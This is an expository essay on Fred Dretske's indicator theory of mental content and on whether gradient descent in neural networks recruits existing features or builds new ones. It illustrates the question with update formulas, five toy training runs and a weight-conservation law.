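# Recruited or built: Dretske's theory of content and features learned by gradient descent

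## What does Dretske mean by recruiting an indicator?

A theory of mental content is meant to explain what makes a physical state inside a creature or machine be about something outside it. The philosopher Fred Dretske developed such a theory, chiefly in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) and *Explaining Behavior* (1988). On his mature view, an internal state comes to represent a condition in the world when learning gives that state control over behaviour because of what it already indicates. He called this step recruitment. His central examples were animals learning from reward. Artificial neural networks also acquire their behaviour through learning, and it is an open question whether gradient descent, the usual way of training them, recruits anything in Dretske's sense.

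Dretske wanted to explain how the meaning of a brain state, as opposed to its electrical properties, could affect what the body does. A man walks to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes there is beer in the fridge. A physiologist can explain the same walk by nerve impulses and muscle contractions, without mentioning beer. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, a sympathetic but critical discussion of Dretske's 1988 book, describe its aim as finding room for both explanations. Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, illustrates the difficulty with a picture of a black horse that covers a hole in a wall. A picture of a white cow would cover the hole just as well, so what the picture shows has nothing to do with its use. If brain states moved the limbs in that way, their content would make no difference to behavior.

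### Natural information

Dretske explains representation in terms of a simpler relation called indication, or natural information. A state indicates a condition when it depends lawfully on that condition, so that the state's occurrence shows that the condition holds, as smoke shows fire. In a standard example, a tree's fifth ring is much wider than the others. In some trees, this indicates that the tree grew most vigorously in its fifth year, whether or not anyone looks at the rings.

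The dependence has to be more than a coincidence. Suppose two rooms in different houses are both at 72°F. As Dretske (1983) explains in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a thermometer in the first room carries information only about that room, because it would not read 72 unless that room were at 72. The other room's temperature could change without changing the reading.

One state nearly always indicates many things at once. If the tree grew in a dry region, the wide ring may indicate heavy rain that year as well as vigorous growth. A signal that carries the information that a shape is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and not a circle. Beliefs are more specific than this, so indication alone cannot be belief. A child can have the concept of water without the concept of oxygen, although whatever indicates water also indicates, by a law of nature,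 that oxygen atoms are present. Indication also differs from belief because it cannot be false. If the ring indicates vigorous growth, then the tree grew vigorously.

### How reliable must an indicator be?

Dretske's early definition is strict. Let C be an internal state and F the outside condition. C carries the information that F holds when

P(F | C, k) = 1, while P(F | k) < 1.

Here k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. For example, if a chess player knows that all but two of the squares a knight could have reached are occupied, the player gets the information that it is on one of the two remaining squares by learning that it is not on the other. For a fuel gauge or a nerve cell, k can be left out, and the first clause then requires that F be certain given C. The second clause rules out conditions that would be certain even without C.

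Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that F and the information that G, each at 0.91, without carrying the information that both hold, since their joint probability may be below 0.9. It is about 0.83 if the two are independent given the signal. Second, information could be lost along a chain of signals even though each link carries it. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may leave A below the threshold. The third reason concerns knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, but any threshold below 1 would count the person as having that information in some cases like this.

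The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* reports the philosopher Jerry Fodor's reply that if each part of a compound representation gets its content separately, the compound can mean "F and G" whatever the joint probability is.

Dretske's strict definition can accommodate the fact that nothing in nature is perfectly reliable, because he holds that talk of information always takes some conditions as fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could snap, but engineers ignore that possibility when they ask how well the needle tracks the voltage, much as people call a refrigerator empty without counting the air molecules in it. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, similarly takes the 1988 book to require a probability of one given fixed background conditions. These conditions can be quite local.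 A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only people press doorbells, but it would stop doing so if the squirrels there started pressing them too.

Indication also has a weaker sense, in which C can indicate F even when P(F | C) is below 1. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, finds this sense in Dretske's later work and complains that Dretske never defined it as clearly as the strict one. Buckner traces this ambiguity to the discussion in Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Indication and adaptation* (1992). Expositors also differ on what indication requires. Lockery and Stich describe it as strong correlation, but a year later Stich, writing alone in *Building Belief* (1990), says the indicator occurs only when the indicated condition does.

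The choice between the strict and weaker notions matters for anything that learns. Animals learn in noisy and sometimes deceptive surroundings, and Buckner argues that an internal state is almost never perfectly correlated with its content during learning. The same must be true of a half-trained network. Only the weaker notion applies to many of these cases, but it makes it harder to say what a state indicates. A state in a bird's brain that correlates imperfectly with flies will also correlate, to differing degrees, with houseflies, prey and small dark moving specks, and we can no longer use the strict definition to pick one of them out.

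### From thermostat to rat

For Dretske, a representation is an indicator that has the function of indicating. A traditional thermostat, for example, contains a strip made of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. The strip's curvature indicates the temperature, and an engineer connected it to the furnace for that reason, so it counts as representing the temperature. But its function comes from the engineer's beliefs and purposes, which are what a theory of content is supposed to explain. Dretske therefore needs a natural process that can give an indicator this function without a designer.

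Dretske finds recruitment in operant conditioning, the kind of learning in which reward changes how often an animal does something. The standard case is a rat in a Skinner box, a cage with a light, a lever and a food dispenser. Let F be the light's being on, M the movement of pressing the lever, and C an internal state of the rat that indicates F. As Lockery and Stich tell it, C at first occurs when the light goes on but does nothing to make the rat press. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. Pressing while the light is off brings no food. Over many trials, C gradually comes to cause M.

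For Dretske, C must gain control over M because it indicates F. The rat's light indicator would not have come to drive the lever press if the food had not depended on the light. Another neural state with the same voltage and wiring would not have come to drive it either, if that state had occurred regardless of the light. The 1983 *Précis* gives the example of a friend who has agreed to announce a visit with three quick knocks, a pause, and three more. The knocking makes the host believe that the friend has arrived, and it also rattles the windows. Any knocking of the same force would have rattled the windows, but only this pattern produces the belief, because it carries the information that the friend has arrived.

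Dretske writes in his 1988 book that once C controls M for this reason, C "acquires, thereby, the function of indicating F" (quoted in Lockery and Stich). From then on, C represents the light. Dretske counts such a state as a belief, or at least a simple forerunner of one.

C still indicates other things besides the light. Stich describes a box in which a single switch turns on the lamp and also closes a second switch, which connects the lever to the food dispenser. In that box, C indicates that both switches are closed, that the laboratory has electric power, and that pressing the lever will now produce food. Dretske replies that C represents only the condition whose indication explains why C causes M. Stich accepts that this rules out the power supply but cannot see how it settles whether C represents "the light is on" or "pressing will produce food", and the example does seem compatible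 with both.

### How a function makes error possible

A diseased heart that pumps blood badly still has the function of pumping blood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories like Dretske's usually hold that a thing's function depends on what past selection favoured it for, regardless of what it does now. A thing can therefore fail to perform its function, and Dretske uses this to explain how a state can be mistaken. Indication alone doesn't allow for mistakes, because a state that occurs without F doesn't indicate F. But a state whose function is to indicate F is mistaken when it occurs without F.

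If a flash of sunlight off a watch sets off C in the trained rat while the lamp is dark, the rat presses and no food comes. C has the function of indicating the lamp, so it misrepresents the lamp as on. The same flash might also have produced C on the rat's first day in the box, but that would not have been an error, because C did not yet have a function. Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, gives a similar example in which a cat that has learned to come running at the sound of food falling into its dish hears someone pour out marbles. Dretske's own example is a child who has learned the word "bird" from corrected examples and then calls an airplane a bird.

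On the strict definition, C must be a perfect indicator of F throughout the learning that recruits it, so C can misrepresent F only after the learning ends or in a different environment. This requires a sharp line between a period of recruitment and a period of use. Buckner objects that learners make mistakes during training and keep improving for decades afterwards, and such a line is hard to find in an animal's life. The weaker notion of indication doesn't require one.

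### What triggers a movement and what explains the wiring

Dretske distinguishes the triggering cause of a behaviour, which sets it off on a particular occasion, from its structuring cause, which explains why C causes M and not some other movement. In an example from Lockery and Stich, a garage door opens whenever the day gets hot. The rising temperature bends the strip in a thermostat, the strip closes a circuit, and a motor lifts the door. This triggering cause doesn't explain why anyone connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps the owner wanted to cool the house, or to let the dog out in warm weather, and that would be the structuring cause. In the rat, the lamp triggers the press, while the structuring cause lies in the weeks of training, when C indicated the light and food followed presses made in the light. Dretske holds that content helps explain behaviour by explaining why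 C came to cause M. Ludwig objects that the content arrives too late to explain this. C has the function of indicating F only once it already causes M, so C's earlier indicating explains the connection, and its function does not. Whether or not this objection defeats Dretske's account of reasons, it shows how much his theory depends on what C indicated during learning.

### The parts of a neural network

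People who study the insides of neural networks face a version of the same problem. *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part i*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, compares the researcher who asks what a network's internal activity represents with the philosopher who asks what physical things in general represent. Applying Dretske's account to a network requires finding things in it that play the roles of C, F and M.

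An artificial neural network is a long calculation built from simple steps. Its basic part is the unit, which holds a number called its activity. To compute its activity, a unit multiplies the activity of each of several other units by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule to the total, such as replacing anything negative with zero. The units are usually arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, for example the brightness of each point in a photograph, and the last gives the output.

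A feature is a unit, or a direction in the network's activity (a fixed mixture of many units), whose value depends on some property of the input. Suppose that a small network receives photographs of the inside of a Skinner box and has to produce a high number when pressing the lever would bring a reward. One of its inner units might become more active whenever the lamp in the photograph is lit. That unit is a feature and plays the part of C, while the lit lamp is F and the high output is M. The weights on the unit's incoming connections determine what it responds to, and its readout weight, the strength of its connection to the output, determines how it affects the output. In a network with many layers, a feature affects the output through all the layers in between, so a single readout weight is a useful simplification.

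Training sets the network's weights, which typically start as small random numbers, so its first outputs are useless. The trainer supplies examples with the desired outputs, and a formula called the loss combines the network's errors on them into a single number, which is large when the errors are large. Gradient descent reduces this number. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this for many thousands of steps or more. Backpropagation calculates those slopes efficiently by starting from the error at the output and working back through the layers to find how much each earlier weight contributed. A weight deep in the network affects the loss only through the connections after it, so its correction depends on them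 too.

The comparison between the rat and the network runs into difficulty here. The rat arrives at the box with a working visual system, and some state in its brain already indicates the light before the first pellet drops. Conditioning, as Dretske describes it, only has to connect that state to the lever press. This is recruitment, in which learning gives an existing indicator control over output because of what it indicates. The network in the example starts with no built-in lamp detector, only random units that may correlate faintly with the lamp among much else. Gradient descent then adjusts a unit's incoming weights and its readout weight in the same steps and from the same errors. Changing the incoming weights so that the unit comes to indicate something new is construction, and in a network this can happen while the unit is gaining control over the output. Whether Dretske's account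 strictly needs a pre-existing indicator depends on how one reads him. But training produced the lamp detector in the finished network, and it is unclear what that unit indicated while it was gaining control over the output, or whether it could have gained that control because it indicated the lamp.

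## Does Dretske's account require the indicator to exist before learning?

Dretske's account of learning in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) fits the network's lamp detector better than it fits the rat. In that account, a child learns what a bird is and finishes the lessons with an internal structure that did not exist before them. In the 1988 book, the learner already has the indicator and acquires only a new use for it. So whether a theory like Dretske's needs a pre-existing indicator depends partly on which book one follows and, for the 1988 book, on how one interprets "because of what it indicates".

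### A structure made by teaching

Dretske's earlier account starts from maps. A patch of blue ink stands for water even where the mapmaker has made a mistake and the ground is dry, because mapmakers use blue ink to carry the information that water is there. In the 1983 *Précis*, Dretske proposes that a piece of brain tissue, to which nobody assigns such a role, acquires one through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, with some kind of feedback, until the child can tell birds from other animals. This training has "created something in the child's head" that responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. The content of the new structure is the information that training developed it to carry. Dretske says only that "how this actually happens is, as far as I am concerned, a miracle".

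Dretske's 1981 theory needs the training to succeed, but how it succeeds seems to make no difference to the content. The child's brain might sharpen a crude bird detector, combine existing detectors for wings and beaks, or grow something entirely new. However, Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, a dissertation on Dretske and Fodor, quotes Dretske's admission that research in developmental psychology might show parts of the analysis to be "factually inadequate".

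But the child's new structure draws on information already present in experience. Dretske guesses that a two-year-old's visual experience is as rich as an adult's. He thinks experience holds information in what he calls analog form, much as a photograph does, with the fact that something is a bird mixed in among its colour, its posture and the branch it sits on. Someone who glances around a well-lit room containing 28 people takes in the information that there are 28 without coming to believe it. To acquire a concept is to develop a structure that extracts one piece of information from this mixture and discards the rest, putting that piece in what Dretske calls digital form.

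Before learning, each of the many visual states that birds produce in the child may already indicate a bird. But no single type of state occurs for all birds, so there is nothing yet for learning to connect to the word "bird". The 1981 account therefore requires the information to be available before learning, but doesn't require a dedicated bird indicator by then.

Dretske also had to say which information the new structure carries, since whatever teaches a child about water also carries information about oxygen. He proposes testing the child on rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If the child doesn't call them water, the properties that trigger the structure are the ones that carry information about water. This test concerns only what triggers the structure. In a footnote, Dretske contrasts his view with accounts on which the behaviour a state produces largely determines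 what the state is about. He also allows that experience may keep refining the child's concept, so the structure's sensitivity can keep changing after it has acquired a content.

### Why Dretske changed the account

The 1981 account says little about how content affects behaviour. Dretske grants in the *Précis* that beliefs have "a hand on the steering wheel", and that his account of them is incomplete. That leaves room for the worry that the structure's electrical properties alone cause the child to say "bird". Dretske described this worry in a 1990 remark quoted in *It Is What You Think*, which discusses whether content can influence action. On this worry, the fact that a state is a belief may be as irrelevant to what a person does as the fact that a brick was made in Hoboken is to its breaking a window. The comparison is awkward for his own earlier theory, because the information that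 training developed a structure to carry is also a matter of history.

By 1984, Dretske already thought that indication was not enough for representation. In *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, he considers a wolf that picks out one sick caribou and ignores thousands of healthy ones. The wolf must have some internal state that singles out defenceless prey, or its choice would be inexplicable. But that state must also guide the chase through the properties that make it a representation. A picture of a horse used to cover a hole fails this test, because it would cover the hole whatever it depicted.

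In the 1988 book, Dretske tries to meet this demand through the wiring. The fact that C indicates F is supposed to explain why C came to cause M. Lockery and Stich reproduce Dretske's diagram, in which an arrow from C to F stands for indication, a second from C to M stands for causation, and a third from the first arrow to the second stands for explanation. The third arrow is new, and it constrains the timing. If C begins to indicate the light on Friday, this can't explain why C gained control of the paw on the previous Monday. In the child, the lessons produce the structure's sensitivity to birds, so the finished sensitivity can't explain how the lessons began to work. The simplest solution is to have the indicator in place before training begins, as in the rat example.

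The argument from timing supports a weaker requirement than this, because conditioning takes many trials. Suppose that a state's influence on the rat's paw grows steadily over a hundred trials, and that the state becomes a good indicator of the light at trial 20. Its indicating the light cannot explain the influence it had by trial 20, but could explain the growth from trial 20 to trial 100, which is most of its influence. The argument strictly requires only that C indicate F before C gains whatever part of its control we are trying to explain. A stricter reader could object that something else gave the state its initial influence, so learning extended an existing link and did not recruit an indicator.

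If content explains wiring, then asking for someone's reasons means asking for facts about how that person learned. Ludwig finds this implausible, because even if we were convinced that a man had existed for exactly five minutes, we would still explain what he did by citing his beliefs and desires. The objection applies whether the indicator came before learning or during it, so it doesn't help us choose between the two.

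### What the 1988 passages require

Two metaphors used to describe Dretske's account suggest that the indicator exists before learning, but it would be a mistake to rest the whole theory on them. In a passage that Lockery and Stich quote, Dretske writes of a state "recruited as a cause of M because of what it indicates about F", and only something that already exists can be recruited. Richardson reports that in the 1988 book an indicator gets its function when learning converts it into a switch for behaviour, which also implies that it was already there. In another sentence that Lockery and Stich quote, Dretske dates the start of C's meaning to the point at which its indicating F first helps to explain something. That leaves open how long C had been indicating F beforehand.

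Dretske's treatment of desire is probably the strongest support in these passages for a pre-existing indicator. As Ludwig summarizes it, a pure desire for some result R is a tendency to build a link between an indicator and M when M leads to R while the indicator is occurring. In a hungry rat, this tendency connects the light indicator to the lever press after a press in the light has brought food. If nothing in the rat yet indicates the light, there is nothing to connect to the press. But the indicator has to be present only on the trials that strengthen the link, and it could have formed shortly before them.

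Ludwig's wording shows how easy it is to overlook the question of timing. He writes that C's "previously indicating" F explains why C causes M, and in the next sentence that "in the period when it was recruited to cause M, it indicated" F. The first phrase puts the indicating earlier, while the second lets it overlap with the recruiting. The difference doesn't affect Ludwig's criticism, because on both versions C's function comes too late to explain why C causes M.

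Other work by Dretske suggests that he did not expect an internal state to keep responding to the same things while it controlled behaviour. In "Misrepresentation", as Richardson explains, an animal that avoids some danger when it senses one sign of it can learn by association to avoid it when it senses another. Learning thus adds to the signs that set off C while C already controls the avoidance. Dretske argues from this that C represents the danger and not the list of signs, since the list keeps growing and the content, he thinks, stays the same. Slater argues that this appeal to learning fails to explain how C could be in error. That is a serious objection to the theory of content, but the example still shows that Dretske let learning change what a state responds to. The example is not a full case of construction, because C could already indicate the danger through the first sign.

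There is also a more general reason to doubt that Dretske meant to exclude constructed indicators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* treats the 1988 book as a refinement of his earlier theory, and Ludwig describes it as building on and modifying the 1981 account. It would be odd for a refinement to drop the case of the child and the bird. The belief Dretske most wanted to explain in 1988 was also about beer in a fridge, and nobody is born with a detector for that. A defender of the strict requirement can answer that learning has two stages, the first of which builds the indicator and the second of which recruits it. This saves the requirement but leaves the first stage about as unexplained as the "miracle" did.

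Dretske's later work doesn't settle whether C's indicating has to come before C's control. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), he compares behaviour to the movement of a cursor on a screen. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and the programming are its structuring causes, and he argues that facts about representation can be structuring causes of behaviour in the same way. The hardware and the program must both be in place before the mouse can move the cursor, but the comparison leaves open whether one of them has to come before the other.

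### Lockery and Stich's criterion

Evidence from sea slugs and other animals suggested to Lockery and Stich that conditioning strengthens weak connections that already exist, whereas an electrician wiring up a thermostat creates a new one. They concluded that this difference is not a problem for Dretske. On their criterion, it is enough that what C indicates explains why this C was selected over others, whether C gains a new connection or an existing one gets stronger.

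On this criterion, conditioning selects among many possible links. The rat in the Skinner box has internal states that indicate various features of its surroundings, and it can make various movements, but only the link from the light indicator to the lever press becomes strong. We can't explain why the other links did not without mentioning the light. Lockery and Stich find the same pattern in Pavlov's experiments, where meat powder followed the sound of a bell whatever the dog did. The state that indicated the stimulus paired with the reinforcement gained control of the response.

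All the indicators in these examples work before training starts. Lockery and Stich relax what Dretske might require of the *connection* between C and M, but they don't discuss a C whose own sensitivity changes during training. Applying their criterion to a constructed indicator is a further step. Their reasoning gives that step some support, because if the physical details of the output connection don't matter so long as indication explains the selection, it is hard to see why the details of the input connections should matter more. But in their examples, what each candidate indicates is already settled, and this explains which one gets the link. If the candidates change during selection, it is harder to say which fact about indication explains the result.

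### Three readings of the condition

The requirement that C come to cause M because it indicates F can therefore mean at least three things. On the *prior-indication reading*, it holds only if C indicated F before C had any control over M. This is the natural way to read "recruited", the switch and Ludwig's "previously indicating". A rat meets the requirement if its light detector works from birth but has no effect on its paws until training. Suppose another rat has a brain cell that at first fires more or less at random and has a faint effect on the paw. Experience then tunes the cell to the light and strengthens that effect at the same time. This rat does not meet the requirement, however well the cell eventually indicates the light.

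The word "any" makes this reading very strict. In the sea slug, touch-sensitive cells already have a weak effect on the gill before training. They would pass only if, as the slug developed, they became sensitive to touch before they connected to the nerve cells that move the gill. It's hard to believe that the content of something an adult slug learns could depend on that. Someone who favors the prior-indication reading might do better to require only that C indicated F before it had the *extra* control that training gave it, though this would be a concession.

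On the *selectivity reading*, which follows Lockery and Stich, the condition holds if learning linked C, rather than some rival state, to M because C indicated F. A rat might have one cell that responds to light, one to a tone and one to vibrations in the floor, each with a weak connection to the paw. Food depends on the light, and only the light cell's connection grows strong. This case meets the condition, even if the cells became sensitive to these things only the day before. In another rat, the light cell happens to lie closest to the nerve that moves the paw, and any reward strengthens the nearest connection. The light cell would have gained control even if the food had depended on the tone. The condition fails here because the cell indicates the light and moves the paw, but does not move the paw because it indicates the light.

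Dretske's theory must explain why learning selects C over rival states, and it must also settle which of the things C indicates it represents. Lockery and Stich illustrate the second problem with one of Dretske's own examples, a bird that learns to avoid foul-tasting monarch butterflies and then also avoids viceroys, a harmless species that looks the same. The bird's internal state indicates both monarchs and the wider class of monarchs and viceroys. Learning could select this state over a beetle detector, for example, without settling which of those classes it represents. The selectivity reading can therefore explain why C got the link, but it does not give C a unique content.

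On the *dependence reading*, the condition holds if C would not have gained or kept its control over M without indicating F. Lockery and Stich suggest something close to this when they write that the light indicator would not have become linked to the movement if the reward had not depended on the light. But they imagine a change in the reward, whereas the dependence reading requires imagining that the reward stays the same and C stops tracking the light. A rat meets the condition if random firing in the same cell, at the same average rate, would not have given the cell control over the paw. It fails if food follows every press, in the light or the dark, and the cell gained control by being active at those moments, because random firing would have worked just as well.

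The word "kept" covers links that arose by accident. Suppose a rat is born with its light cell already driving the lever press, and the link would fade if those presses stopped bringing food. Then the fact that the cell indicates the light may explain why the link survives, though not how it began. Dretske never applies this idea to recruitment in the *Précis*, but he allows something similar for knowledge in a note, where he writes that an existing belief can become knowledge if the right information later sustains it.

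Like other counterfactual tests, the dependence reading fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose reward links the light cell to the paw because the cell indicates the light, but ordinary growth would have made the same link a week later anyway. The rat would have ended up with the connection whether or not the cell indicated anything, so the test gives the wrong answer. The usual repair is to ask about the process that actually made the link, in this case whether *reward* would have connected the cell to the paw if the cell had not indicated the light.

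## What does gradient descent do to a feature and to its use?

The three readings of Dretske's condition differ on which changes inside a learner matter, and on their order and causes. These facts are hard to establish in an animal, but in a neural network they follow from the training formula. For a network with one hidden layer, the formula is short enough to work through by hand and has two parts, one for a feature's readout weight and one for its incoming weights.

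### The two updates

For a hidden unit j, let x be the list of input numbers, w_j the unit's incoming weights, w_j·x the weighted total and φ the unit's fixed rule. The value of the feature is then h_j = φ(w_j·x), and the network's output is the sum of all the features, each multiplied by its readout weight a_j:

output = Σ a_j φ(w_j·x)

Let e be the residual error, the target minus the output, and let the loss be half the average of e² over the training examples. If a_j rises by a tiny amount, the output on each example rises by that amount times h_j, and half the squared error falls by that amount times e × h_j. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how steeply the loss falls as the weight rises. With a step size η, this gives

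change in a_j = η × average of (e × h_j).

An incoming weight affects the output less directly. Raising the weight on one input number changes h_j at a rate equal to that number times φ′(w_j·x), the slope of the unit's rule at its present total. The readout weight then scales the effect on the output. So

change in w_j = η × a_j × average of (e × φ′(w_j·x) × x).

According to the readout formula, a feature gains influence to the extent that it already rises and falls with the residual error, which is the target minus the current output. A feature that is low whenever the output ought to be higher is just as useful, because the formula gives it a negative readout weight. The error depends on all the features together, so how much influence one feature gains also depends on the others. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) points out that the hidden units of such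 a network affect one another's training only through the residual error. A perfect lamp detector gains no influence if other units have already brought that error to zero.

The average in the readout formula measures indication only imperfectly. Suppose the target averages 3 and the output averages 0. A unit whose value is always 1 will then gain readout weight, although its value indicates nothing about the input. The unit only shifts the output upward. This problem does not arise when the errors average zero, as in the example below.

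The error reaches the incoming weights only through the readout weight, a_j, so training reshapes a feature only to the extent that the output already uses it. If a_j is exactly zero, the incoming weights don't change at all, however badly tuned the feature is. Their update also depends on the slope of the activation function. ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero, has a slope of zero wherever the total is negative, so a ReLU unit learns only from the examples that activate it.

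*Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) writes the updates to a ReLU unit's incoming weights and readout weight using the same list of numbers, D_j. For squared error, D_j is the average of e × φ′ × x. The incoming weights change in proportion to a_j × D_j, and the readout weight changes in proportion to w_j·D_j. So gradient descent has no separate stage for finding a good indicator before connecting it to the output.

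### Five training runs

A very small network shows how the two updates interact. Let F be +1 when the lamp in the Skinner box is lit and −1 when it is dark. Let N be +1 or −1 depending on something irrelevant, such as which way the rat is facing. F and N are independent, and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The network has one hidden unit, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs unchanged, so its feature is h = w1·F + w2·N. The network's output is a·h, and the target is F. This is easier than finding a lamp in a photograph, because the network receives F as a separate number.

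The residual error is (1 − a·w1)F − a·w2·N. The products of F and N average to zero, and with a step size of 0.5 the updates become

change in a = 0.5 × [w1 − a(w1² + w2²)]

change in w1 = 0.5 × a(1 − a·w1)

change in w2 = −0.5 × a²·w2.

The correlation between h and F is w1/√(w1² + w2²). It measures how well the feature indicates the lamp, in the weaker sense that allows errors. The table follows five runs to convergence and lists the weights in the order a, w1, w2.

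| Run | Start | After one step | At convergence | Correlation of h with F | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All weights train | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.18, 0.249, 0.597 | 0.891, 1.122, 0 | 0.32 → 1 | 0.482 → 0 |
| 2. Feature frozen | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.18, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.32 throughout | 0.482 → 0.45 |
| 3. Feature unused at the start | 0, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.891, 1.122, 0 | 0.32 → 1 | 0.5 → 0 |
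| 4. Feature uninformative at the start | 0.1, 0, 0.6 | 0.082, 0.05, 0.597 | 0.897, 1.115, 0 | 0 → 1 | 0.502 → 0 |
| 5. As run 4, with w1 held at 0 | 0.1, 0, 0.6 | 0.082, 0, 0.597 | 0, 0, 0.591 | 0 throughout | 0.502 → 0.5 |

In run 1, the feature starts as a poor lamp detector that the output hardly uses. The first step nearly doubles the readout weight and also raises the feature's correlation with F from 0.32 to 0.38. By the fifth step, the readout weight is 0.64 and the correlation is 0.86. The loss falls below 0.001 on the eleventh step.

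The first step raises the output's sensitivity to the lamp, a·w1, from 0.02 to 0.0448, an increase of 0.0248. The new readout weight with the old feature would have contributed 0.016 of this increase, or about 64 per cent. The new w1 with the old readout weight would have contributed 0.0049, or about 20 per cent. The remaining 16 per cent arises only because both changed. This joint part of each step shrinks towards zero as the steps get smaller, but throughout the run the size of each change still depends on how far the other has gone. By the sixth step, the change in the feature contributes slightly more than the change in the readout weight.

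Gradient descent removes the noise more slowly. The update to the noise's weight, w2, contains a² because the noise passes through the readout weight, a, to cause an error, and the error passes back through a to correct w2. The first step removes only half a per cent of w2. By the tenth step, when the feature strongly affects the output, each step removes about 39 per cent.

Run 2 starts from the same weights, but training changes only the readout weight. That weight begins with the same increase, from 0.1 to 0.18, and then levels off at 0.5. Increasing it further would add more error from noise than the extra signal would remove. For a frozen feature whose correlation with F is ρ, the lowest possible loss here is ½(1 − ρ²), which is 0.45. The network has made the best possible use of an indicator it already had, but its loss is only a tenth lower than if its output were always zero.

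Run 3 starts with the readout weight, a, at zero, so the first step can't change the feature. It changes only a, which rises from 0 to 0.1 because h already correlates with F. In that step, the network recruits an existing indicator without building one. The resulting weights are exactly those at the start of run 1, so the two runs are identical from there. Run 1 can therefore be seen as starting one step after a pure case of recruitment, although someone who saw only its starting weights couldn't know whether its readout weight of 0.1 came from training or chance.

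Engineers often start training in this way. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which analyses networks that divide their work among many subnetworks, shows that if the readout starts at zero, the first update leaves every hidden activity unchanged. LoRA, a common method for adapting a finished network, adds two small layers of weights, A followed by B. According to *Stable-LoRA* (2026), the usual choice is to start A at random values and B at zero. The first step then changes only how the network uses A's random features. Starting both layers at zero would prevent training, because each layer's update is multiplied by the other layer's weights.

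Run 4 starts with a feature that carries only noise and no information about the lamp. Its small effect on the output only does harm, so the first step reduces the readout weight from 0.1 to 0.082. The same step raises w1 from 0 to 0.05, because the output lacks F and a nonzero readout weight lets that error reach the incoming weights. The feature now has a correlation of 0.08 with F, which is enough for the readout weight to start rising, to 0.092 on the second step and 0.121 on the third. By the fourth step, w1 is 0.196, close to its value at the start of run 1, and the loss falls below 0.001 on the fourteenth step. Starting with no indication of F delayed the network by three steps.

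Run 5 repeats run 4 with the same starting weights, target and training rule, but holds w1 at 0, so the feature can never come to indicate the lamp. The readout weight keeps falling, by about 18 per cent per step, and is 0.014 after ten steps. It recovers in run 4 because w1 can change there, which allows the feature to become informative.

Run 5 ends with a = 0 and w1 = 0. Releasing w1 there would change nothing, because the update for a is zero without some correlation and the update for w1 is zero without some use. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves a model of this kind exactly and identifies such points as saddle points, where the loss is level but the weights are not at a minimum. Any small nudge to a or w1 would start training again. A network with random starting weights is extremely unlikely to land exactly on such a point.

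### Why use and strength grow together

The two updates are linked in some networks. For each hidden unit, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant throughout training. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved this in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* for units that are linear or use ReLU or a close relative of ReLU. The proof concerns gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

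For a unit with one readout weight, the derivation takes a few lines. Under gradient flow, a_j changes at the rate given by the average of e × h_j, so a_j² changes at the rate

2a_j × average of (e × h_j).

The sum of the squared incoming weights, ‖w_j‖², changes at twice the product of w_j and its own rate of change, which is

2a_j × average of (e × φ′(w_j·x) × w_j·x).

For a linear or ReLU unit, multiplying the total, w_j·x, by the slope, φ′(w_j·x), gives the unit's value, h_j. The two rates are therefore equal, and a_j² − ‖w_j‖² cannot change. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, connects such laws to symmetries in a network's weights, by analogy with the conservation laws of physics. Here the symmetry is that doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its readout weight leaves the output unchanged.

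The law implies that a unit's readout weight can grow in size only if its incoming weights grow too, with the squared size of each increasing by the same amount. Du and colleagues infer that if a network starts with small weights, the difference between the two squared sizes stays close to zero, so every unit's incoming and outgoing weights remain about equally large. Such a network can't end up relying heavily on a unit whose incoming weights have stayed tiny. The law doesn't apply to a frozen feature, as in run 2, because training can't change its incoming weights.

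But the law describes the size of the incoming weights, not directly what the feature indicates. In the first step of run 4, the readout weight falls and ‖w‖² drops from 0.36 to 0.359, yet the feature becomes a better indicator of the lamp because a little of its strength has moved from the noise to F. Growth in strength and improvement in tuning are therefore separate changes, although the same errors cause both.

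The conserved difference also affects whether the feature's use or its tuning improves first. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues found that, in their model, if the incoming weights start out much larger than the readout weight, training first makes the best use of the feature as it stands, much as in run 2, and later slowly improves its tuning. If the readout weight is much larger, the feature becomes well tuned before the overall strength of the output has changed much. If both are small and about equal, the feature also becomes well tuned first, while its effect on the output is still slight, and then the incoming and readout weights grow together. In run 1, a² − ‖w‖² starts at −0.39, which is not extreme, and use and tuning improve side by side.

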